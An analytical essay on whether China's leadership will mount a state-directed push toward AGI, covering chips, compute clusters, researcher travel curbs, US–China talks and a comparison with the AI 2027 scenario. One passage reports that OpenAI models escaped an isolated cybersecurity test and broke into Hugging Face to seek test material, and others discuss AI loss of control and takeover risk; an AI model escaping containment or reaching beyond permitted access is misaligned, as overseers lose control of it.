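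The pattern doesn't give a clear prediction for the present. Chinese models are near the frontier, which favours control, but the economy was still weak when Singer and Sheehan wrote in July 2025, which favours growth. They noted that these two factors had not favoured opposite policies since 2017 and didn't say which would have more influence.

Events since then look more like control, including the veto of the Manus sale, the travel restrictions on AI specialists and the talk of limiting foreign access to Chinese models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. But much of this is meant to stop technology from leaking out of China, unlike the ideological control of 2021, and Moonshot could still release Kimi K3 openly.

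With only four periods, many other theories could also fit. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 coincided with the Party's centenary and a campaign against the wealth of technology tycoons, so it may have had little to do with confidence about AI.

If China's leaders do loosen political control over AI when they think the country is behind, that control would stop restraining them just when the hawks needed it to. The hawks would be telling Xi that China had fallen behind, and in 2023 the leaders reacted to that news by loosening the rules for private companies, which they left in charge of the work. Doing the same again would speed up those companies, but it would not create the nationalised programme described in *AI 2027*.

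### Loss of control

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first he had attended in person. Outsiders previously had only summaries of his most detailed remarks on AI, but Xinhua published this speech in full. He asked how humans can get along with thinking machines, according to Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). In the second of his four proposals, on risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses so that AI would always remain under human control.

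Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) as a risk of AI in particular. When he raised it with the Politburo in January, he was talking about future technologies in general.

She isn't sure how much Xi meant by it. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or simply the use of domestic technology. The best sign that Xi was thinking of dangerous behaviour by AI itself is that he distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones (内生和衍生风险), since an inherent risk presumably comes from the model rather than from misuse. But an essay in Qiushi the day before had defined human control much more broadly, to include people keeping their own judgement. In June, Wang Xiaowei had raised similar worries in the journal Red Flag Manuscripts about people confiding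 in chatbots and relying on them for writing and translation.

Xi compared AI to a legendary horse that can cover a thousand li in a day, and said that it should run both fast and steadily. He didn't propose going slower. Two days later, a commentator on Qiushi's website explained that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without steadiness.

On 24 July, Zhong Yan discussed a real case on the same website. OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong wrote that something people had long feared had finally happened, explained the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips covers the planet with them, and reported that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. But Zhong blamed the American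 preference for leaving AI to the market, and insisted that refusing to develop AI was not the answer. A Chinese official could easily conclude from this that the danger comes from American laboratories and that Chinese ones, under better supervision, can carry on.

The strongest warning came on 16 November in *How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance*, a Qiushi essay signed Qing Yuan. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals humans don't expect and risks to human survival might even appear. Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

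There are good reasons not to treat the essay as a change of policy, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst", so Qing may not have meant that AI would rapidly improve itself. However, the essay says elsewhere that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution. The warning is also only one sentence in a long article about international cooperation, which also covers faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and the lack of computing in poor countries.

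The same issue of Qiushi carried a far more relaxed article by the philosopher Zhou Guoping. He describes AI as a machine rather than a new species, sees no clear sign that it will become conscious, and advises readers to do what they love and leave AI to be brilliant. If the editors had wanted to prepare the Party for an emergency, they probably would not have run the two articles together.

Qing also doesn't call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs points out. Party editors are willing to print calls to slow down when they come from a scientist. In early 2026 Zeng Yi, the researcher who has warned the UN about extinction, told People's Daily that it was better to slow the pace a little than to rush for quick results. China Daily ran the English version under the headline "Better slow than sorry" (*Superintelligence development*, 2026).

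Articles that explain Xi's words call for supervision instead. Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, opened a 1 December article in People's Daily with Xi's July remarks on risk. Zhang wants entry controls for high-risk uses, audit trails and people who can step in when a system fails. The article lists systems running out of control among the dangers but doesn't mention an intelligence explosion or human survival.

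Fear of losing control of AI would restrain Xi only if he thought China could avoid the danger by holding back, and hawks would argue that it couldn't. The fear would also no longer restrain him if he trusted the Party to supervise its own AI. Official commentary from 2026 already leans toward such trust, since it presents good regulation as a way for China to develop AI quickly.

### The economy

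Xi's economic priorities leave little room for a giant AI project. In a December 2025 speech, part of which Qiushi published the following February, Xi put domestic demand first. He wanted to raise household incomes, revive investment, get overdue bills owed to companies paid, and curb "involution", competition in which companies cut prices until hardly any make a profit. Xinhua's summary mentions AI Plus and AI regulation in only a few words of a long list.

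The case for diffusion has become more explicit since then. On 14 November 2026 Qiushi's website summarised an article by Yang Rudai, an economist at Peking University, who argues that AI's economic value increasingly depends more on how much of its ability becomes productivity growth than on how fast that ability improves. Small companies can already use a general model cheaply, but many can't reorganise their production around it. If Yang is right, a more capable model would do little for a furniture factory that keeps poor records, and the money for a giant training run would be better spent on training workers and cleaning up data.

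Concern about jobs is a more awkward argument for the cautious approach. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then stopped publishing the figure for a while. The November article urges officials to be careful about how far and how fast labour-intensive industries adopt AI. But the everyday uses that the cautious approach favours would also put people out of work soonest, whereas training a frontier model eliminates no jobs until someone uses it. AGI is a larger threat, because it could by definition do most of the office work that graduates hope for, but it is further off.

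Local debt is an equally uncertain constraint. Singer and Sheehan report that by 2023 many local governments could not pay salaries. Yet two years later, local governments and state companies with billions of dollars in debt were rushing to install DeepSeek's models, partly because officials wanted to attract investment and look competent. Liaoning, a province of old heavy industry, promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

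The leadership dislikes this kind of duplication. Xi warned in January about scattered efforts, and Qiushi's website has published a call for tighter rules on how local governments attract companies. Hawks could use this complaint to argue for a single national project, which might waste less than thirty provincial ones.

The central government could probably pay for such a project. The economist Michael Pettis, also at Carnegie, argues that Beijing can prevent defaults because it controls the financial system, though someone still has to absorb the losses from bad investments. Sinification's note on Di Dongsheng's essay about AI rivalry suggests that China may have its own AI bubble, in an economy built to tolerate inefficiency. It calls Xi's faith that AI can fix the country's problems "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence.

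Xi has accepted large economic losses before, as when he cracked down on tutoring, an industry worth tens of billions of dollars. But the economy was booming then, and he might be more careful when it is weak. Hawks would therefore do better to present AGI as the cure for slow growth than to ask him to sacrifice growth for it.

### Doubts about language models

A leader who doubts that today's methods lead to AGI has no reason to hurry, and Party journals contain plenty of arguments for that doubt. In Red Flag Manuscripts in June 2026, Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, described large models as systems that compress huge amounts of data, find patterns in it and use them to make predictions. Yang warned against "large-model worship" (大模型崇拜), idle equipment and duplicated projects, and rejected the Western habit of using ever more chips and electricity. Yang recommended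 small, specialised models and a measure called "intelligence density", meaning the useful results a developer gets from each unit of resources.

Zhou goes further and argues that machine learning can't produce a revolutionary idea, because it accepts whatever most people already believe. If AI had existed in Galileo's time, he writes, it would have insisted that the sun goes round the earth and found Galileo guilty.

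Zhou underrates what a model can do with evidence that contradicts the majority, and Yang concedes that AI is beginning to make scientific discoveries. Yang's advice also suits a country short of chips so well that it is hard to tell whether Yang's doubt came before the shortage or grew out of it. Robin Li of Baidu, who has called today's AI far from AGI, knows the technology better than most officials, but he also sells AI applications.

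These doubts are more a reason to avoid a giant training run than a reason to avoid pursuing AGI. Song-Chun Zhu, for example, thinks the big companies are on the wrong path, but he wants state support for his own approach. The five-year plan's promise to "explore development paths" for general AI leaves room for people like him. A government that supports several paths has to divide its money, and probably its chips, among them.

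The people who build the leading models seem to have fewer doubts. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. The fear of a lead that nobody can close depends mostly on the second belief.

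Technical doubt is probably the most fragile restraint, since one convincing demonstration by a Chinese company could end it.

### Too few chips

China still depends on foreign suppliers for advanced training chips, as Yang admits in the same article. That is an obvious reason not to enter a race against a rival that has far more of them. Using chips for a giant training run also leaves fewer for the applications AI Plus calls for.

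But a chip shortage can also be a reason to concentrate resources, because it is wasteful for several companies to train similar models separately when chips are scarce. Yang praises the whole-nation system for avoiding duplication.

Which argument wins depends on how many chips the next important model needs. Suppose that ten companies each own 20,000 advanced chips:

- If the model needs 15,000 chips, every company can train it alone, and the state gains little by taking over.
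- If the model needs 100,000, no company can train it, but the state could by combining the chips of five.
- If the model needs a million, the state would fail even if it took them all.

Scarcity therefore favours concentration only in the middle case. The numbers are invented, and in practice engineers would struggle to combine different kinds of chips in different cities. DeepSeek has also shown that clever engineering can reduce the requirement, while the Americans may keep raising it by training larger models.

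Singer and Sheehan explain that the American chip controls of 2022 had only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that the rules allowed. But by mid-2025 a lack of advanced chips may have been delaying DeepSeek's next model. If frontier models come to need more chips than any one Chinese company owns, the companies might ask the state to organise a shared pool of chips, and hawks would no longer have to overcome the companies' resistance.

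Unlike the other restraints, China's limited chip supply doesn't depend on what Xi believes. If he became convinced tomorrow that AGI was two years away, China would still have the same number of chips.

### Talks with Washington

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. Two months after the May meeting, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina that the two governments' dialogue on AI was "still taking shape". In September the American government announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios.

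The day after the November meeting, held at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. According to jacquesthibs, Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. But Trump gave no details, and Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's short record of the meeting adds little beyond the principle that AI should always be under human control, which Xi had already stated in July.

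Neither leader has publicly accepted a limit on how large a model his country may train or how fast its models may improve. Neither has said how the two countries would check on each other. Xi could order a big push toward AGI without breaking any published agreement.

The talks still give Xi something to lose, since an emergency AGI programme could set off a spiral of mutual fear if American intelligence discovered it. An incident channel could also calm both sides after an accident like the one at Hugging Face. Xi would have less reason to hold back if he thought that the Americans would tighten their chip controls anyway, or that he could keep the programme secret.

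China's offer to poorer countries may restrain its leaders more, because the offer doesn't depend on Washington. At the Shanghai conference in July, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to help developing countries build and regulate AI. Xi said there that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, according to a Xinhua commentary. Schaefer sees the popularity of open Chinese models as a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. A big push that kept the best models closed would put that opportunity at risk, though so would the limits on foreign access that Beijing was already considering.

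### Is the caution a pose?

A country that is behind in a race has good reason to recommend caution. The leading country may slow down, which lets the other catch up, or refuse and look reckless. Under this theory, Xi would give up nothing by warning about AI, and he could stop as soon as China took the lead.

The timing of Beijing's warnings suggests that its caution is at least partly sincere. According to Lu, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models were far behind. They started to talk about it more as those models approached the frontier. If caution were only a trick to slow the Americans, Beijing should have used it most in 2023, when it was furthest behind.

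Lu doesn't conclude that the concern about safety is sincere. She thinks China may want to look like a credible world leader in AI, and that showing such concern could help it win foreign customers. That would also be a pose, but one suited to a country that is catching up. She also notes that, whatever its leaders say, China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

Beijing's reaction to American calls for a slowdown is harder to explain as a trick. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the industry "pace the frontier", and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. A government that only wanted the Americans to slow down should have welcomed the proposal. But China dismissed the latest American warnings about AI as "fearmongering", Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times. Chinese officials may have suspected that an agreed slowdown would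 freeze the American lead, or that the Americans wouldn't keep to it. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang found scepticism but not outright rejection in China's technology and policy circles.

Much of the 2026 writing on loss of control appeared in Chinese, for Chinese readers, as did the scientists' remarks that Logogram collected. This is also evidence that China's concern about losing control of AI is not purely a pose. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described.

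But China has accepted setbacks in AI, such as the months Baidu waited to release its chatbot, mainly for the sake of censorship. It has so far given up very little out of fear of runaway AI. That fear would be much easier to believe if regulators made a Chinese company hold back a powerful model because it might escape control, even though an American rival would pull ahead as a result.

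## What a full commitment would look like, and how far China has gone

If Xi ordered a big push toward AGI, he might not announce it, so outsiders would have to infer it from what happened to China's chips, laboratories and researchers. By early December 2026 the state had considerably tightened its control over researchers, but it was not known to have taken the companies' chips or merged their laboratories.

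### Signs of a big push

The best sign of a full commitment would be pooling chips in a few very large clusters. This would be hard to fake, because companies that gave up their chips would have to ration their own products, and customers would notice. It would also be hard to hide completely, because a cluster of several hundred thousand chips uses as much electricity as a medium-sized city and needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But a photograph doesn't show who is using a data centre or what for, so a state programme could operate inside one that looks commercial.

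A merger of the leading laboratories would be nearly as hard to hide. Some, such as Zhipu (Z.ai), have public shareholders and must report major changes to them. Researchers abroad would also notice if their Chinese colleagues all stopped publishing. State direction without a merger is easier to hide, since an official can privately tell a chief executive what to work on.

Other signs would be easier to hide or to misread:

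- The state could hide a dedicated budget in military or state-bank accounts. It could also fake one by putting a new label on old spending.
- News of travel limits on researchers usually leaks, but a government that only wanted to keep technology at home would impose them too.
- Anyone can check whether a company still offers its best model for download. If it stops, though, the reason may be profit or fear of hackers.
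- A target date for AGI costs nothing to announce, and Xi could also set one in secret.

| Sign | Latest evidence | Date | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips pooled in a few huge clusters | One cluster of 100,000 domestic accelerators, probably less than 5% of China's AI compute | July 2026 | Barely |
| Laboratories merged or under state direction | DeepSeek is partly state-owned, but the companies are in a price war | July and August 2026 | Slightly |
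| Dedicated budget | 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure by 2030, with no known share for AGI | September 2026 | No |
| Secrecy and travel limits | Families of some AI and chip executives need permission to go abroad | September 2026 | Yes, in part |
| End of open release | Officials discussed limits in July, but the best downloadable model is still Chinese | December 2026 | No |
| AGI as a dated goal | The five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" | March 2026 | No |

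### Chips and clusters

At the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 exaflops of computing power for AI, 177% more than a year earlier, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). An exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second. Nvidia's H100, the 2022 chip analysts use as a yardstick, delivers about a thousandth of an exaflop at the 16-bit precision Chinese officials usually quote. The official total therefore equals roughly 2.2 million H100s.

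That figure presumably includes old and idle chips and leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The US government publishes no equivalent count. *Deep Dive · AI & National Security*, a personal blog, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 5%. That estimate is shaky, but American companies clearly have several times as much compute as China.

The gap between the largest clusters is harder to measure. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that in July the state-backed manufacturer Sugon announced the first Chinese cluster to combine 100,000 accelerators using only domestic technology. Even if every accelerator were as fast as an H100, the cluster would hold less than 5% of the national total. The accelerators are probably slower. Chinese engineers told Asia Society's visitors to the Shanghai AI conference that Huawei's chips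 are about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and one described them as "less than H100". By comparison, Elon Musk said in July 2025 that his company xAI was already training on about 230,000 Nvidia chips in a single cluster.

Chinese companies still train the country's best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. This would complicate a secret programme, because Washington could find out about a data centre in Southeast Asia and have it cut off. The state would probably bring the work home and accept slower chips. If several leading companies switched to worse domestic chips for no commercial reason, that would be a strong sign of a big push. Zhipu has trained a version of one model on Huawei chips, so the switch is possible, but Paul Triolo expects companies with reliable access to Nvidia's chips to move gradually.

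China is making more of its own AI chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The company's new Atlas 950 system, due in full at the end of the year, can link as many as 8,192 newer chips so that they work almost like one computer. Triolo expects the first users to be state-backed clouds, telecom operators and laboratories that need an all-Chinese system. He also reports that the government is working with Huawei, other chip designers and the manufacturer SMIC to allocate advanced production. The state already has some influence over who gets new chips, and in a big push it could send most of them to one project.

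At the same conference, officials and engineers presented a national computing grid. It sounds like the pooling that a big push would need, but so far it is mostly an inventory. Gao Wen, the laboratory head who has written that strong AI is on its way, described three stages:

- In the first stage, which is about 70% complete, the country's computing resources go into a single database that updates in real time.
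- Over the next five years, the grid should start to coordinate tasks within companies or between companies that agree to cooperate.
- In the last stage, tasks would move between providers without users knowing where the work happens. Gao thinks this could take one or two decades.

Gao wants people to be able to use computing power as conveniently as electricity. Even though he is one of the more hawkish scientists, he presented a timetable far too slow for a race.

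Beijing's city government has a more immediate plan to add 50,000 petaflops (50 exaflops) in the second half of 2026, after adding 22,000 in the first half, according to *China, long seen as the world’s factory* (Iris Deng, 2026). That would bring its total above 130,000 petaflops. The planned addition is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, or 2% of what the country had in June. The city wants the capacity for a "token economy", in which businesses buy AI output much as they buy electricity. Nothing suggests that it will all go into one cluster.

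The national target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops. Reaching it from the June figure would require growth of about 40% a year, far below the past year's 177%. Chinese officials often set targets they can easily beat, but a government planning to race for AGI this decade would probably not plan for slower growth.

### Money and ownership

The same industry plan calls for 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of investment in information infrastructure by the end of 2030. The four largest American spenders announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese figure covers communications networks as well as data centres, and companies such as Alibaba have large budgets of their own. But the plan isn't on the scale of an emergency programme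 to overtake the United States.

China's computing plans also put spreading the use of AI ahead of training giant models. The industry ministry wants small companies to use "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks", which would do little for a giant training run. The chief engineer of a research academy under the ministry, He Baohong, said attention had shifted from building data centres to whether businesses can find and use the computing power in them.

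The state is also buying shares in AI companies. Alvin Graylin, one of Asia Society's visitors, found that both central and local governments want stakes in start-ups, but companies that hope to expand abroad often resist because state ownership puts off foreign customers. They would not be able to refuse in an emergency programme. Market forces have meanwhile partly consolidated the industry, which leaves Xi fewer laboratories to combine if he ever wants to. More than 100 models were on show at the Shanghai conference in 2025, and far fewer a year later.

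### Researchers and models

The clearest change in 2026 was in how the state treats AI researchers. Travel restrictions began at DeepSeek early in the year and by May covered other private companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that people doing advanced and strategically important work needed official approval to go abroad. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

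New exit rules that took effect on 15 September let the government stop citizens from leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological security" or break the rules on importing and exporting technology. A political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) said the terms are vague enough to apply to almost anyone. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean summary of that report, notes that China had long restricted nuclear scientists, university researchers and employees of state companies.

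China's AI policy most closely resembles its old weapons programmes in its treatment of leading researchers, who now face some of the same limits as nuclear scientists. But these limits only stop people from leaving the country. They don't determine what anyone works on, and DeepSeek's researchers still work for the company rather than the state.

The government's handling of Manus was similar. After it vetoed the start-up's sale to Meta, some of Manus's former investors repurchased the company in August, according to Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026). Beijing removed an American owner but let private investors replace it. Manus makes an AI agent rather than a frontier model, so the case has more to do with keeping technology Chinese than with reaching AGI.

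Limits on open models would be more significant, but it isn't clear how far they will go. The proposals reported in July ranged from restricting foreign access altogether to stopping foreigners from downloading the models. Officials also considered restrictions on sending AI training data abroad, according to TechRepublic. Yet the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that month that nobody had pressed them to close their models. He suggests that they may not have heard about the plan, officials may have disagreed about it, or it may have been narrower than it sounded. Five months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best model that anyone could download, so any limits had not yet stopped open releases.

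The companies would have mixed feelings about a ban on downloads. Graylin reports that Chinese users pay little for text models, and a growing share of the companies' revenue comes from abroad. A ban that still allowed online access might bring them more paying customers, but it would make foreigners less willing to build products on Chinese AI.

### How far behind China is

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

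The estimates differ mainly because they measure different skills. Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which cover many kinds of task. Companies can train their models for well-known tests, and Chinese laboratories can copy ordinary skills from publicly available American models. Copying is harder in cybersecurity, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their best hacking models. The estimates were also made seven weeks apart, and a single model release can change the gap by weeks or months.

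Both estimates probably understate the American lead. Raschka compared publicly available models, but the leading American companies have stronger ones they haven't released. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, but they tend to release quickly, which suggests they have less in reserve.

Forecasters at Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would be as good as Anthropic's Fable 5 by March 2027. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro may have matched it by December 2026. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Sentinel used a different index of ability.

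A three-month gap does little to help the hawks' case, because it suggests that China can stay close to the frontier with a small share of the world's compute and without a big push. They would do better to cite the cybersecurity gap, which is longer and which touches on an existing worry of Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, about American hacking models. Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because if AI progress doubled in speed, a country that stayed three months behind would be twice as far behind in ability.

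### *AI 2027* and what happened

The *AI 2027* chapter in which China "wakes up" is set in mid-2026, so its main predictions can now be compared with events.

| | *AI 2027* | Reality in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI compute | Equal to 3 million H100s | About 2.2 million in June, by the official count |
| Compute added in a year | 1.5 million | About 1.4 million |
| Gap with the best American models | About six months | About three months in general, six to seven in cybersecurity |
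| Leader's decision | Commits fully to a big push | No known order |
| Laboratories | Share ideas at once and merge within a year | Compete with each other |
| Central site | A zone at Tianwan, with power for the world's largest single cluster | None known |
| Compute pooled | Almost half of China's total | No known pooling between companies |
| New chips | More than 80% go to the zone | No known single destination |
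| Researchers | Will move to secure housing | Stay at their companies but need permission to travel |
| Spying | Agencies plan to steal an American model | US accusations of distillation |

The scenario was nearly right about how much compute China would add. Its new chips come from smuggling, legal imports and about two million Huawei 910Cs, far more than Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. The real mix was probably different, but the similar totals show that China could expand its compute this quickly without a big push, so rapid growth in its data centres is poor evidence that Xi has ordered one.

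The scenario was also nearly right about when Beijing would become alarmed. Chinese officials started to worry about American frontier models in mid-2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. But in the scenario that alarm leads to nationalisation, whereas the real government held seminars, restricted travel and drafted rules.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, judging by measures such as test scores and company revenue. They thought most of their qualitative predictions were on track, as was most of the growth in compute. The leading American company was zero to two months ahead of its American rivals, rather than the three to nine months in the scenario. They did not grade the chapter about China because its events were still in the future, and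 the AI Futures Project's list of posts up to early October shows no later grading.

So far, China has the compute that *AI 2027* described but not the political changes. It is too early to treat the chapter as refuted before 2027 is over, because it may only be late. The scenario came out in April 2025, and at 65% of its pace, the events of mid-2026 would arrive around March 2027. But the 65% figure predates Mythos, and it measures technology. Xi's decisions needn't follow at the same speed, or at all.

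### Companies that race without an order

All the signs of a big push are state actions, so a race run by private companies alone might not show up in them. In June DeepSeek said it hoped to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). Zhipu planned to spend the money from a share listing in China on pursuing AGI. ByteDance was reportedly building a rival to Mythos by August. DeepSeek has also started developing its own chip for running models, according to Human Rights in China.

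American companies already race in this way, with giant clusters, closed models and executives who give dates for AGI. If Chinese companies did the same, some of the dangers of a race would follow, because a company afraid of losing may skip safety tests even if Xi hasn't told it to hurry. Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that companies short of compute are more likely to test less thoroughly.

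However, Chinese companies would find a race much harder to pay for. They earn little from text models at home and have less access to private capital than American companies, and Semafor warns that their price war could wipe out profits. Their idea of AGI may also be more modest. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company with that goal has less reason to commit all its resources to a single giant model.

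A private race could make a state race less or more likely. As long as the companies keep up, Xi has little reason to take them over. But if they run out of money or chips just as the Americans pull ahead, they might ask the state for help, and officials could attach conditions such as shared research or closed models. DeepSeek is already counting on the state to support it. A big push could begin as a series of such rescues, without anyone in Beijing having argued for a race to AGI.

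### Preparations with another purpose

China is also building, for other reasons, much of what a big push for AGI would need. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes official policy with the slogan "the government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state plans power plants together with data centres, and Yu reports that China has twice the energy capacity of the United States. Since 2022 the state has put data centres in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. It also guarantees customers for domestic chips by telling state-linked cloud providers to buy them. These policies make sense for a country that wants cheap AI in every factory and fears American sanctions, whatever its leaders think of AGI.

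The same facilities could still serve an AGI programme later. Officials could use the grid's database to locate existing chips, and the arrangements for allocating SMIC's production to direct new ones. Spare electricity would help even more, since a large cluster needs its power in one place. If Xi changed his mind, he could move much faster than if China were starting from nothing.

He still couldn't turn the grid into a giant cluster by issuing an order. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which works best when the chips are close together and of the same kind. China's chips are spread across many cities and come from many manufacturers. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect mixed chips to slow the Chinese project even after it has gathered 40% of the country's AI compute in one zone. The grid is better suited to running finished models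 for many users, which is what its planners say it is for.

Some facilities would be harder to explain as preparation for everyday AI. Small businesses don't need several hundred thousand of the country's best chips connected in one building for a single training run. The five-year plan calls for feasibility studies of ultra-large clusters, so the government has at least considered building such a cluster. If it builds one, who can use it will matter more than its size. A shared facility that companies can rent would fit the present policy, while one reserved for a single state-directed team would be very close to the project in *AI 2027*.
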